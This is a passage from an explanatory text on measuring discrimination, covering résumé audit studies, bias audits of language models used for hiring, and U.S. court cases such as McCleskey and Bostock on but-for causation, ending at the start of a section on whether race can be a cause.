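Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés, half with white-sounding names and half with black-sounding names. They assigned the names at random, and the two groups had nearly the same qualifications. In each group, 72 percent of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years in one and 7.83 in the other. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white names and 6.45 percent of those with black names. The gap of 3.2 points is about four times its standard error, so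 chance is a very unlikely explanation. An applicant with a white name had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with a black name about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience.

A better résumé helped the white names more:

| | Weaker résumé | Better résumé | All |
|---|---|---|---|
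| White names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

The improvement is statistically significant at the 10 percent level for white names and far from significant for black names. Federal contractors and firms that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers showed about the same racial gap as other employers.

Most employers showed no preference that the experiment could detect, and 83 percent of the advertisements led to no callbacks at all. Employers favoured the white names in 8.4 percent of cases and the black names in 3.5 percent, so we cannot infer from the average effect what happened to any one applicant.

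Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that employers could not have produced this gap without using race. An employer who ranks résumés by quality and calls everyone above a line would treat the two groups alike, whoever else had applied, because the random draw made them equally good. They also consider an employer who wants interviewees to match the local population and holds black applicants to a higher standard because a disproportionate number have applied. If this explained the gap, it should be smaller for managerial jobs, since black people are underrepresented among managers, but it was no smaller. An employer with too many black applicants to choose from should also give more weight to the quality of their résumés, and these employers seem to have given it less. Even if employers did behave this way, they would be using race.

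### One hundred and eight employers

A study of newspaper advertisements can show that some employers discriminate, but not which ones, because each employer receives only a few applications. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), designed their experiment to find out. They applied to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent eight applications to most jobs, in four pairs, each with one distinctively white name and one distinctively black name.

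Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications from October 2019 onwards, pausing for several months during the pandemic. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with black names. After allowing for other features of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. That is 9 percent of the contact rate for black names, compared with 50 percent in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Part of the difference arises because employers in the later study contacted a much larger share of applicants, so a gap of the same number of points is a smaller percentage of the contact rate. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large employers may be less biased.

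The gap varied widely between companies. Companies received fewer than 800 applications each on average, so the measured gaps would differ somewhat even if every company behaved the same way. After removing the variation due to chance, Kline and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, nearly as large as the average gap. They also estimated that the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost.

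The researchers then asked which companies they could confidently name as discriminating. Testing 108 companies separately at the usual 5 percent level would flag about five even if none discriminated, so they used a method that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged companies to at most 5 percent. It flagged 23 companies for discrimination against black applicants, of which about one might be a false alarm.

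On average, employers contacted men and women at the same rate, but the gap between the two rates varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, more than the racial gap did. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, much like the manager who turned women away from the warehouse and men away from the front desk. The average alone would not have revealed this discrimination.

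### Averages over many experiments

Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments and summarise each with a *positive response ratio*, the minority group's callback rate divided by the majority group's. The ratio is 6.45/9.65 = 0.67 for Bertrand and Mullainathan and 23.0/25.1 = 0.92 for Kline and colleagues. A *meta-analysis* averages the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise experiments.

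IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* reports that applicants whose race, ethnic identity or national origin differs from the majority's get 29 percent fewer positive responses on average. Applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent get 41 percent fewer. The penalties for older applicants (34 percent) and disabled applicants (41 percent) are at least as large as the average ethnic penalty, although some employers may have had legitimate reason to think a disability would affect the work.

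These averages are probably too high, because a small experiment that finds a large gap is easier to publish than one that finds none. Researchers can check for this by testing whether less precise experiments report larger gaps, and then estimate what a precise one would find. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) did this with 283 hiring studies covering about 1.4 million applications, and many of the gaps shrank. After this correction and an adjustment for differences in study design, Asian applicants received 7 percent fewer positive responses, a gap within the margin of error.

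In the latest meta-analysis, *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) compared hiring with renting a home, using 2,928 estimates from studies published between 2000 and 2024. They found that racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15 percent stronger in hiring than in renting, or 7 percent stronger in a separate analysis that corrected for publication bias. Discrimination by social origin, however, was much stronger in renting. They suggest that landlords use class to judge the risk of unpaid rent, while racial prejudice may matter more where people work together every day.

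Lippens found that employers in Western Europe discriminated more by race and ethnicity when unemployment was high, perhaps because an employer with many applicants loses little by rejecting good ones. He found no such pattern in North America.

Averages for sex conceal important differences, as they do in Kline and colleagues' data. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American audit studies with 243,202 applications and found no significant gap between men and women overall, but important differences between types of occupation. IZA World of Labor reports that employers have tended to favour men for male-dominated jobs, such as truck driving, and women for female-dominated jobs, such as nursing.

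### What else a name tells an employer

Assigning names by coin toss guarantees that the name is unrelated to the rest of the résumé, but employers may still infer more than race from it. An employer who reads "Latoya" may imagine a poor family, and an employer who rejects her for that reason may be reacting to class. This would violate Woodward's second condition, because the name would affect the callback by a route that doesn't go through race.

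It matters where the employer's guess about class comes from. If he assumes that Latoya is poor because he assumes she is black, his decision still depends on race, and class is only a mediator. The difficulty arises if these particular names suggest a poorer background than black applicants have on average, or if the white names suggest a richer one. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names do have this fault. They looked up the share of mothers who had finished high school:

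| | All births in the group | Births with the experiment's names |
|---|---|---|
| White girls | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| Black girls | 70.2% | 61.0% |
| White boys | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Black boys | 68.9% | 66.7% |

The racial gap in mothers' education is about 14 points among all girls but 31 points among girls with the names used in the experiment. For boys, the gaps are about 15 and 25 points.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class explained the callbacks by comparing names within each of four groups defined by race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have done better, but they did slightly worse in all four groups. Among the black women, Aisha had the lowest callback rate, 2.2 percent, although 77 percent of the mothers of Aishas had finished high school. Latonya had one of the highest, 9.1 percent, although only 31 percent of the mothers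 of Latonyas had finished high school. Employers also gave some preference to applicants with addresses in richer neighbourhoods. If black names had mainly signalled poverty, a good address should have helped them more than white names, but it did not.

This is fair but not strong evidence against the class explanation. Each group had only nine names, with about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of class. The test also works only if employers know roughly which names belong to educated families. Kline and colleagues had more names and far more applications for each, and still could not detect any difference between first names within a race and sex. That makes it more likely that employers infer little from these names besides race and sex.

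Signals of other attributes raise the same question. Researchers usually indicate that an applicant is gay by listing membership of a gay or lesbian organisation, but an employer may dislike activists of any kind. To address this, Kline and colleagues listed political or academic clubs for some of their other applicants. They found no significant penalty for the LGBTQ clubs.

### When the spread is unequal

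The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a harder objection in the early 1990s, when most audit studies used actors. A matched comparison can show a gap even if the two groups are equally good on average and the employer treats everyone alike.

Suppose an employer cares about quality q, which is the sum of what the researchers have matched, x, and everything else, u. He accepts anyone whose q is above a bar c. In both groups u averages zero and follows a bell curve, but its standard deviation, σ, may differ. The share of a group that passes is

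P(pass) = 1 − Φ((c − x)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Now let σ be 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other, and let the bar be 2 above the average of the matched applicants. In the first group, the bar is 2 standard deviations up and 2.3 percent pass. In the second it is only 2/1.5 = 1.33 standard deviations up, and 9.1 percent pass. The employer has used the same bar for everyone, yet one group succeeds four times as often.

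If the researchers had sent much stronger applicants, the result would reverse. With the bar one unit below the average, 84 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second pass. Which group seems to suffer discrimination therefore depends on how strong the researchers made their applicants.

In studies that use actors, u is any trait the researchers failed to match, such as charm or quickness. Bertrand and Mullainathan also note that the actors know the purpose of the experiment and may behave accordingly, and that because actors are expensive, studies hire few of them, so one badly matched pair can drive the result.

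In a correspondence study, the employer sees only what the researchers wrote, so a difference between groups in the spread of ability can matter only if he believes in it. He might think that black applicants vary more in ability than white ones, and call more of them when he wants exceptional people or fewer when he wants to avoid bad ones. But then he is treating applicants differently because of what he believes about their race. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, and Kline and colleagues point out that the Civil Rights Act generally prohibits it, as it does prejudice. The objection about unequal spread is therefore much weaker against a correspondence study that only tests whether employers use race. It remains serious if the researcher wants to distinguish a belief about spread from a lower opinion or dislike of black applicants, or to predict what would happen at employers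 with different hiring standards.

In 2012, the economist David Neumark showed how to correct for unequal spread when researchers have varied the quality of the applications. If a better résumé raises x by the same amount in both groups, it moves the group with the wider spread fewer standard deviations towards the bar. The group that moves less must therefore have the wider spread, and the ratio of the two movements gives the ratio of the spreads.

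Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Besides their own sorting, they ranked résumés by the callbacks that the contents predicted and compared the lower half with the upper half:

| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, white names | 7.18% | 13.60% |
| Callbacks, black names | 5.37% | 8.60% |
| Distance to the bar, white names | 1.46 σ | 1.10 σ |
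| Distance to the bar, black names | 1.61 σ | 1.37 σ |

The callback rates are converted to distances from the bar using the bell curve. A better résumé moved applicants with white names 0.36 standard deviations closer to the bar and applicants with black names 0.24 closer. If a better résumé was worth the same to both groups, the spread for black names must be about 0.36/0.24 = 1.5 times as wide as the spread for white names.

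A wider spread should have helped black names, since the bar was high. If the bar had been the same for both groups, employers would have called back about 16 percent of those in the lower half, but they called back 5 percent. So the correction makes the discrimination look worse. Neumark applied a full statistical version of this correction to the same experiment and also found discrimination against the black names.

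A better résumé helped black names less than white ones, which counts against the opposite assumption, that the spread is narrower for black names. If it were 10 to 20 percent narrower, the same bar for both groups would produce gaps like those in the table, but a better résumé would then have helped black names more.

The correction works only if employers value a credential equally, whoever holds it. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest why they might not: employers with hundreds of résumés to read may stop when they reach a black name and never see the credentials. A better résumé would then do little for black applicants even if the two spreads were identical, and the discrimination itself would produce the figure of 1.5. We cannot tell from the callbacks alone which explanation is right, but both imply that employers treated black names worse. The objection therefore does not explain away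 the gap in this experiment, although it could in another.

### Hiding the attribute

An experimenter can also hide the attribute from the decision-maker. From the 1970s, American orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen, so the jury could hear the musicians but not see them. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied the change in a 2000 paper. If juries had been marking women down, women should have done better once the screen went up.

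Orchestras chose when to adopt screens, rather than being assigned them at random, and they did so at a time when more women were training as musicians. The screen may also have changed who auditioned, since women who had thought they had no chance might now try. Goldin and Rouse therefore compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They concluded that the screen made a woman more likely to advance and to be hired.

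The result is less firm than its fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse warned that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that the effect in the semifinal round was persistently in the opposite direction. Their data support the view that some juries favoured men, but not a precise estimate of how much. Bertrand and Mullainathan regard such natural experiments as very informative but very hard to find.

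### Software that reads the résumés

The name swap is easier to run on software than on an employer, because a researcher can submit the same application under both names. An employer who has read Emily's résumé will notice when it arrives again from Lakisha. A language model with no memory of earlier sessions can assess each version as if it were new, so the researcher sees both outcomes for one application. She should still repeat each request, because many models give varying answers to the same text.

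The results have differed. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three models that measure how well a text matches a query to rank more than 500 real résumés against job descriptions. The models ranked résumés with white names higher in 85 percent of the tests, and those with women's names higher in only 11 percent. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had several commercial chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to black men than to white men with similar qualifications. An and colleagues estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

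Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, found that the models favoured black over white applicants and women over men when the request included realistic context, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates differed by as much as 12 percent, and instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the gap.

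These experiments used different tasks as well as different models, so their conflicting results don't mean that any of them is wrong. A name may affect a ranking by similarity differently from a chatbot's judgement. An employer therefore can't rely on a published test of another system. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the employer would have to test the current model with the instructions it actually receives.

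Software probably does not explain the differences that Kline and colleagues found between companies. The gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, which they take as a sign that screening algorithms were not the main cause. Their experiment ended before employers could use the chatbots that later researchers tested.

### From a callback to a job

All the correspondence studies stop at an early stage of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan call their outcome crude because applicants care about the job and the wage, which the two researchers could not measure. Fewer interviews normally mean fewer offers, but the size of the final gap depends on what happens at the interview.

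"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" found callback rates of 9.65 percent for résumés with white names and 6.45 percent for those with black names, a ratio of 1.5. If employers hire one in five of the people they interview, whatever their race, then 1.93 percent of applicants with white names and 1.29 percent of those with black names get a job, and the ratio is still 1.5. If interviewers also prefer white candidates by 1.5 to 1, the ratio grows to 2.25. It could also shrink. An employer who sets a higher bar for black applicants at the first stage will interview only strong ones, and a fair interviewer would then hire more of them. Field experiments that followed applicants through to job offers suggest that the gap usually grows, with about half of the discrimination arising before the callback and the rest after it.

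The experiments also cover only some ways of finding work. Many people get jobs through friends or relatives, which fictitious applicants don't have. If employers who recruit that way discriminate more, or if black applicants have fewer contacts to help them, the studies understate the disadvantage.

Passing an audit doesn't show that a company treats people equally. Kline and colleagues say that a firm could offer a passed audit in its defence but would probably need more evidence, because bias may appear only at a later stage, or only among applicants more or less qualified than the invented ones. They are also unsure whether a failed audit would win a disparate treatment case by itself. They recommend using the results to decide which companies the authorities should investigate.

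## The but-for test in a single case

An authority choosing which companies to investigate can work from averages, but a rejected applicant who sues has to prove something about her own case. In American law, she must often show that her race was a *but-for cause* of the decision, a factor without which the decision would not have happened. A callback experiment can't settle this for any one applicant, though it limits the possible answers.

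### From an average to one applicant

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each résumé to an employer under a single name. If an employer ignored Lakisha's résumé, nobody could see how that employer would have treated the same résumé from Emily. We can observe only one of a person's potential outcomes. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Random assignment solves the problem for averages, but it does not identify the particular résumés that would have done better under a white name.

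Still, the two callback rates restrict what could have happened to one applicant. If we could see each employer's response to each résumé under both names, every résumé would fall into one of four groups:

| | Call with a black name | No call with a black name |
|---|---|---|
| Call with a white name | Both | White only |
| No call with a white name | Black only | Neither |

The experiment gives three facts about the sizes of these groups, as shares of all résumés:

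both + white only = 0.0965

both + black only = 0.0645

white only + neither = 0.9355

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that "white only" exceeds "black only" by 0.032. No share can be negative, so "white only" is at least 0.032, and the first line shows that it is at most 0.0965. An applicant with a black name who got no call belongs to "white only" or "neither". The chance that a white name would have brought her a call is therefore

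at least 0.032 / 0.9355 ≈ 3.4 percent

at most 0.0965 / 0.9355 ≈ 10.3 percent

The lower figure is exact if the "black only" group is empty, meaning that no employer would have called an applicant under a black name and ignored the same applicant under a white one. An employer who wanted more black staff might have treated the two names that way. Some employers in the experiment did favour the black names, but they were comparing different résumés and may have preferred the résumé rather than the name. The upper figure requires that no résumé would have got a call under both names, which is hard to believe. If the two responses were unrelated, the chance would be 9.65 percent. A strong résumé probably helps under either name, so the true chance is likely to be lower. All these figures are also subject to sampling error in the callback rates.

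In a civil case, the complainant generally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. An applicant who relied on this experiment alone would fall far short of that standard, because employers also ignored 90 percent of the résumés with white names. Even evidence of extreme bias by a single employer might not be enough. If an employer calls 40 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of equally good black applicants, the chance that a rejected black applicant would have been called if she were white is between 33 and 44 percent. The lower limit can exceed one half only if the employer calls more than half of the white applicants. The complainant would need evidence about her own application, such as a remark by the manager or the résumé of the person he called instead.

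An average of zero also leaves individual cases uncertain. Suppose a company calls 10 percent of applicants under either name, and so passes an audit. The "white only" and "black only" groups are then the same size, anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of all résumés. At the upper end, one in nine rejected black applicants would have got a call as a white applicant, and an equal number of résumés would have gained from a black name.

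### Warren McCleskey's sentence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) turned on the same step from a pattern to a person. In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during an armed robbery, and recommended the death penalty. He later challenged the sentence in federal court with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. These were the shares of defendants who received a death sentence:

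| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 4 percent of black defendants and 7 percent of white defendants received death sentences. As at Berkeley, the totals are misleading, because most black defendants were accused of killing black people, and Georgia rarely imposed the death penalty in those cases.

After allowing for 39 nonracial factors, one of the study's models found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants whose victims were white as for those whose victims were black. The ratio of the probabilities is smaller. The defendant's own race made much less difference, with an odds ratio of 1.1. The most important counterfactual for McCleskey therefore changed his victim's race rather than his own.

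Baldus testified that race had the most influence in cases of intermediate severity, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. McCleskey's case was one of these. Among these cases, 34 percent of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14 percent of those with black victims.

The Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, assumed that the study was statistically valid. But he held that under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by the states, McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. McCleskey's expert had testified that the models described average effects and that statistics could not give the answer in a particular case.

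Powell gave several reasons for treating the Georgia figures differently from the statistics the Court had accepted from Rodrigo Partida, the Texas prisoner who challenged the choice of grand jurors, and from complainants in employment cases. An unexplained gap in the decisions of one employer or one jury commission may reflect a consistent policy, but the Georgia figures came from hundreds of different juries. Employers and commissions apply a fairly short list of criteria, while a sentencing jury may consider anything about the defendant and the crime. Employers and commissions can also explain their decisions in court, whereas lawyers may not question jurors about the motives for their verdict.

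Powell's point about hundreds of juries is strong. If some juries gave race great weight and others ignored it, the average does not show which kind McCleskey had. Powell was less convincing when he added that the state need not explain the sentence because McCleskey had committed a crime punishable by death. The crime made him eligible for a death sentence, but it does not explain why he received one when about two thirds of defendants in comparable cases with white victims did not.

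Justice Brennan, in dissent, worked out what the study implied for one defendant. Of every 34 people sentenced to death in cases like McCleskey's, 14 would have received the same sentence if their victims had been black, and 20 would not:

(34 − 14) / 34 ≈ 59 percent

He concluded that the jury would more likely than not have spared McCleskey if the officer had been black. The same formula, with rejections in place of death sentences, gives 3.4 percent for the rejected applicant: (93.55 − 90.35) / 93.55. The answers differ because employers reject nearly everyone under either name, while death sentences were much rarer when the victim was black.

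Brennan treated 59 percent as exact, but it is a lower limit. If some defendants escaped a death sentence because their victims were white, the true share is higher. The calculation also assumes that the study allowed for every other difference between the cases, since nobody had assigned the victims at random. The trial judge had doubted this, finding the data incomplete and noting that adding 20 more factors to the largest model sharply reduced the statistical significance of race.

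Brennan did not think McCleskey needed to prove what had motivated his jury. He relied on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, under which the Court had struck down sentences when the procedure created a substantial risk of arbitrary results. He argued that because no jury may convict someone who is only probably guilty, a state should not execute someone whose sentence probably depended on race. The majority answered that this argument would extend to other punishments and other groups, and that McCleskey should present it to the legislature.

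Powell and Brennan thus wanted the same figures to prove different things. The study could not show the purpose of twelve particular jurors, but if its adjustments were sound, it showed a better than even chance that the victim's race decided the sentence. After he retired, Powell told his biographer that his vote in McCleskey was the one he would change. Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the study's cases to their final outcomes. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found a 17 to 1 gap in executions by race of victim, much wider than the gap in death sentences.

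### Two ways to change a man's sex

Nobody knew why McCleskey's jury sentenced him to death, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the employers did not dispute their reasons. The justices still disagreed about the counterfactual. Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay, and a funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she would live and work as a woman. The question was whether an employer who fires people for being gay or transgender does so "because of" their sex, which Title VII forbids.

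Justice Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, noted that an event can have many but-for causes, so sex need not be the only or main reason for an employer's decision. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the resulting crash. Likewise, an employer who dismisses any woman he learns is a Yankees fan, but keeps male fans, breaks the law even though supporting the Yankees is also a cause of the dismissal.

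He then imagined two employees who are attracted to men and who are alike to the employer in every other way, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer dismisses only the man, it dismisses him for something it accepts in a woman. Changing his sex would change the outcome, so sex is a but-for cause. Justice Alito, dissenting, added two more employees:

| Employee | Attracted to | Attracted to own sex | Employer's decision |
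|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Dismisses |
| Woman | Men | No | Keeps |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Dismisses |
| Man | Women | No | Keeps |

Alito pointed out that the two people who lose their jobs, a gay man and a lesbian, share neither their sex nor an attraction to men. Both are attracted to their own sex, and he inferred that this is the employer's real motive. If a tester keeps that fact the same and changes the gay man's sex, the employee is now a lesbian, and the employer still dismisses her.

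The instruction to change one thing at a time can't settle this dispute. The table contains three facts about each person: their sex, the sex they are attracted to, and whether the two are the same. Any two of these determine the third, so a tester who changes a man's sex must also change one of the other two facts and has to decide which.

Gorsuch defended his choice partly by considering what the employer must do to carry out its policy. He imagined a model employee who brings a wife, Susan, to the office party. Whether this employee is fired depends on whether they are a man or a woman. Alito replied that the employer already knew the employee's sex, had no objection to it, and learned only their orientation at the party. He also described an employer whose application form asks whether a person is gay and hides the person's sex. Gorsuch compared this to a form with one box for anyone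 who is "either black or Catholic", and said that an employer breaks the law by rejecting everyone who ticks it, even without learning which they are. The comparison is imperfect, since anyone who ticks Gorsuch's box has at least one protected characteristic that counts against them. But it shows that an employer can't escape a rule about race or sex by leaving someone else to apply it.

The majority did not think it mattered that an employer treats men and women equally as groups. An employer who dismisses Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough has discriminated twice. Gorsuch relied on a 1978 case in which a Los Angeles employer made women pay more into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but any particular woman might die as early as a man. The law in such cases concerns what happened to one person, so an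 average effect of zero is no defence.

Taken literally, Gorsuch's but-for comparison finds no effect of sex when an employer that objects to any same-sex attraction dismisses a man attracted to both sexes. If he were a woman and still attracted to both, the employer would dismiss him anyway. This result is odd because the same employer would be liable to a gay man. One could consider the attractions separately and say that the employer objects to his attraction to men but accepts it in women, though this compares how the employer treats a trait rather than asking what would have happened to this man.

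A similar dispute divided the Court in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), over a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors hormones to treat gender dysphoria but lets them prescribe the same drugs for certain other conditions. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a transgender boy whom the law denies testosterone would not get it even if his sex at birth had been male, because he would still lack a permitted diagnosis. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, held the purpose of the treatment fixed and reasoned that the law lets boys, but not girls, take medicines that help them look like boys. The majority upheld the law under the Equal Protection Clause without deciding whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII.

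### Does the test decide anything?

Before the Court decided Bostock's case, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (2020) that such tests can't determine whether an act is discrimination. They agreed with the result Gorsuch would reach, and two of them had filed a brief for the employees, but they objected to the reasoning on both sides.

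The but-for test comes largely from accident law. If a driver hits a pedestrian, we ask whether the injury would still have happened if he had not driven there. This removes an event, whereas in a discrimination case we change a feature of a person. Dembroff and colleagues argue that we can't do this and keep everything else the same, because people judge dress, manner and partners by what they expect of each sex. If we imagine a man in a dress as a woman in the same dress, the convention is no longer broken, and to keep it broken we would have to change the clothes. They conclude that choosing between these comparisons already involves judging which expectations an employer may enforce, and that the test's result restates that judgement as if it were a finding about causes.

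As evidence, they note that people change the test to suit the case. In their account, when the subject is sex, conservatives keep any breach of convention the same in the comparison, because changing only the person's sex would make separate bathrooms count as discrimination. When the subject is race, the same people change only markers such as skin colour, which makes affirmative action count as discrimination.

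They propose to ask instead for a *social explanation*. When a father won't let his daughter Oona watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, her age in years does not explain his decision by itself. His decision is explained by what people expect of children. A court would first establish what people associate with being male or female, then ask whether those associations explain the employer's act, and then decide whether acting on them is wrong. The but-for test can miss such explanations. For example, a manager dismisses both men and women who are emotional and caring at work because he despises qualities he thinks of as feminine. Each employee would still have been dismissed if their sex had been different, yet ideas about women explain every dismissal.

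Mossé and colleagues reply that this explanation is causal too. One can ask whether Oona could have watched the programme if she had been an adult, or if people had different ideas about childhood. In the first case, her position in the existing categories changes, and in the second, the categories themselves change. Mossé and colleagues call the corresponding notions *attribute discrimination* and *norm discrimination*. A claim against the manager who despises feminine qualities fails as attribute discrimination but can succeed as norm discrimination, because he would not have dismissed those employees if people did not look down on qualities associated with women.

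Mossé and colleagues also show how a causal model could support the employees in *Bostock* on different grounds from Gorsuch's. Gender would have four values: men and women who conform to expectations, and men and women who do not. A man with a male partner is a nonconforming man, so changing his partner's sex changes his gender. The dissenters would leave sexual orientation out of gender and hold it fixed. Mossé and colleagues concede a large part of the critique by accepting that the choice between these models is partly moral, but they reject the conclusion that causal models can't represent discrimination.

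I think another reply to the critique is that its force depends on what the parties dispute. In Cathy Carson's case against Bethlehem Steel, the company denied that race had played any part, so what it would have done with a black worker of the same record was a question of fact that evidence could answer. In *Bostock*, the parties agreed on the facts and disputed only how to classify them, so a counterfactual could do little more than restate their disagreement. The critique is therefore strongest where employers admit the reason for their decision but deny that it amounts to race or sex.

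Dembroff and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their own proposal. If an employer never promotes anyone who has missed a day's work, women lose out because they do more of the caring at home, and a social explanation covers both this case and an outright refusal to promote women. The line between disparate treatment and disparate impact then disappears, although American law gives employers different defences for each. The last stage of their inquiry also needs a moral theory of which expectations are harmful, which they say they have no room for in a short essay. Judges who disagreed about *Bostock* would probably disagree about that theory too.

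### Two sufficient reasons

The but-for test has another weakness, unrelated to how one defines race or sex. Suppose a manager hiring drivers rejects every black applicant and every applicant without a licence.

| | Has a licence | No licence |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant | Hires | Rejects |
| Black applicant | Rejects | Rejects |

A manager rejects a black applicant who has no licence. If the applicant had been white, the manager would still have rejected him for the missing licence. If he had had a licence, the manager would still have rejected him for his race. Neither factor is a but-for cause of the rejection, though nothing else explains it. Race makes no difference to the outcome for this applicant because he has no licence. On Woodward's account, it is still a direct cause of the manager's decisions, because it would make a difference if an intervention gave every applicant a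 licence.

The limits of 3.4 and 10.3 percent apply only to the share of applicants for whom a white name would have changed the result. An employer who stops reading at a black name treats every black applicant worse because of race, including the many he would have rejected after reading the whole résumé. The share of applicants who suffered discrimination could therefore be far above 10.3 percent, and the callback rates put no upper limit on it.

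Whether the driver has a claim depends on the statute. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a black-owned television company claimed that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. Comcast gave business reasons, such as weak demand. The company sued under Section 1981, a law that dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. The appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that race need only have played some part in the refusal. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the complainant must show, from the first filing to the end of the case, that race was a but-for cause, a rule under which the driver without a licence loses.

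Title VII is more generous, because Congress amended it in 1991 so that a complainant can win by showing that race, sex or another listed characteristic was a *motivating factor* in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Gorsuch noted in *Bostock* that an employer can sometimes be liable under this standard when sex was not a but-for cause, though he did not need the standard to decide the case. The driver can therefore win under Title VII if he proves that the manager took his race into account. But if the manager shows that he would have rejected the driver anyway, the court can't award damages or the job. It can only declare the conduct unlawful, forbid it in future and make the employer pay legal costs. The amendment separates two questions that the but-for test combines, whether race influenced the decision and whether it changed the outcome.

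Before *Comcast*, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, federal courts generally applied the motivating-factor standard to race claims under both Title VII and Section 1981. The difference in standards since *Comcast* matters because Section 1981 covers contracts outside employment, which Title VII does not.

Justice Ginsburg agreed with the but-for rule in *Comcast* but objected to the company's view that Section 1981 covers only the final decision on a contract. On that view, she wrote, a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and black borrowers for five. The Court left the point open. If she is right, the driver could complain about how the manager handled his application as well as the result. When an employer reads white people's applications but throws away black people's unread, race is a but-for cause of that treatment, whether or not the black applicants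 have a licence.

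## Whether race or sex can be varied

The but-for test requires a court to imagine the complainant with another race or sex. The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about what else would change with a man's sex, but they all assumed that it made sense to imagine changing it. Some statisticians reject that assumption because they think a sentence beginning "if she had been white" has no definite meaning, and they conclude that race and sex are not causes.

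### Holland's objection

The objection is best known from a 1986 article by Paul Holland, who compared three explanations of a student's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. An experimenter could coach some students and not others, so coaching can be a cause. Studying is a doubtful case because it is voluntary and nobody can verifiably impose it. Holland called being a woman an attribute. He held that an attribute can't change unless the person becomes someone else, so the third explanation means only that women do better than men on the exam.

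Holland required only that a cause could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even if the experiment would be unethical or too expensive to run. His motto was "no causation without manipulation". According to the legal scholar James Greiner in *Causation and Manipulation*, Holland and Donald Rubin coined it together. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland argued that researchers are wrong to read the "race effects" in their regressions as causal. He thought race was still useful in causal studies because the effect of a real intervention may differ between races. If tutoring raises black students' marks by 8 points and white students' by 5, the cause is the tutoring, and race helps to describe how its effect varies.

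The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument in five premises.

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, one that he or she could not have lacked.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no sentence of the form "if this person had been of another race, then …" can be true, except in an empty sense.
4. So race has no defined effect on any individual.
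5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

It follows that race is not a cause. The "empty sense" in the third premise comes from logic, where a common convention counts any "if" statement whose condition is impossible as true. So "if she had been white, the firm would have hired her" and "if she had been white, the firm would have rejected her" are both true, and neither supports her claim.

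The fundamental problem of causal inference is that we see only one of a person's potential outcomes. The fourth premise goes further, implying that a black applicant has no second potential outcome at all. The claim that a decision would have differed had the applicant's race differed would then be meaningless, and no evidence could support it. Holland wrote that, since he was white, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been black.

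### Marcellesi's reply

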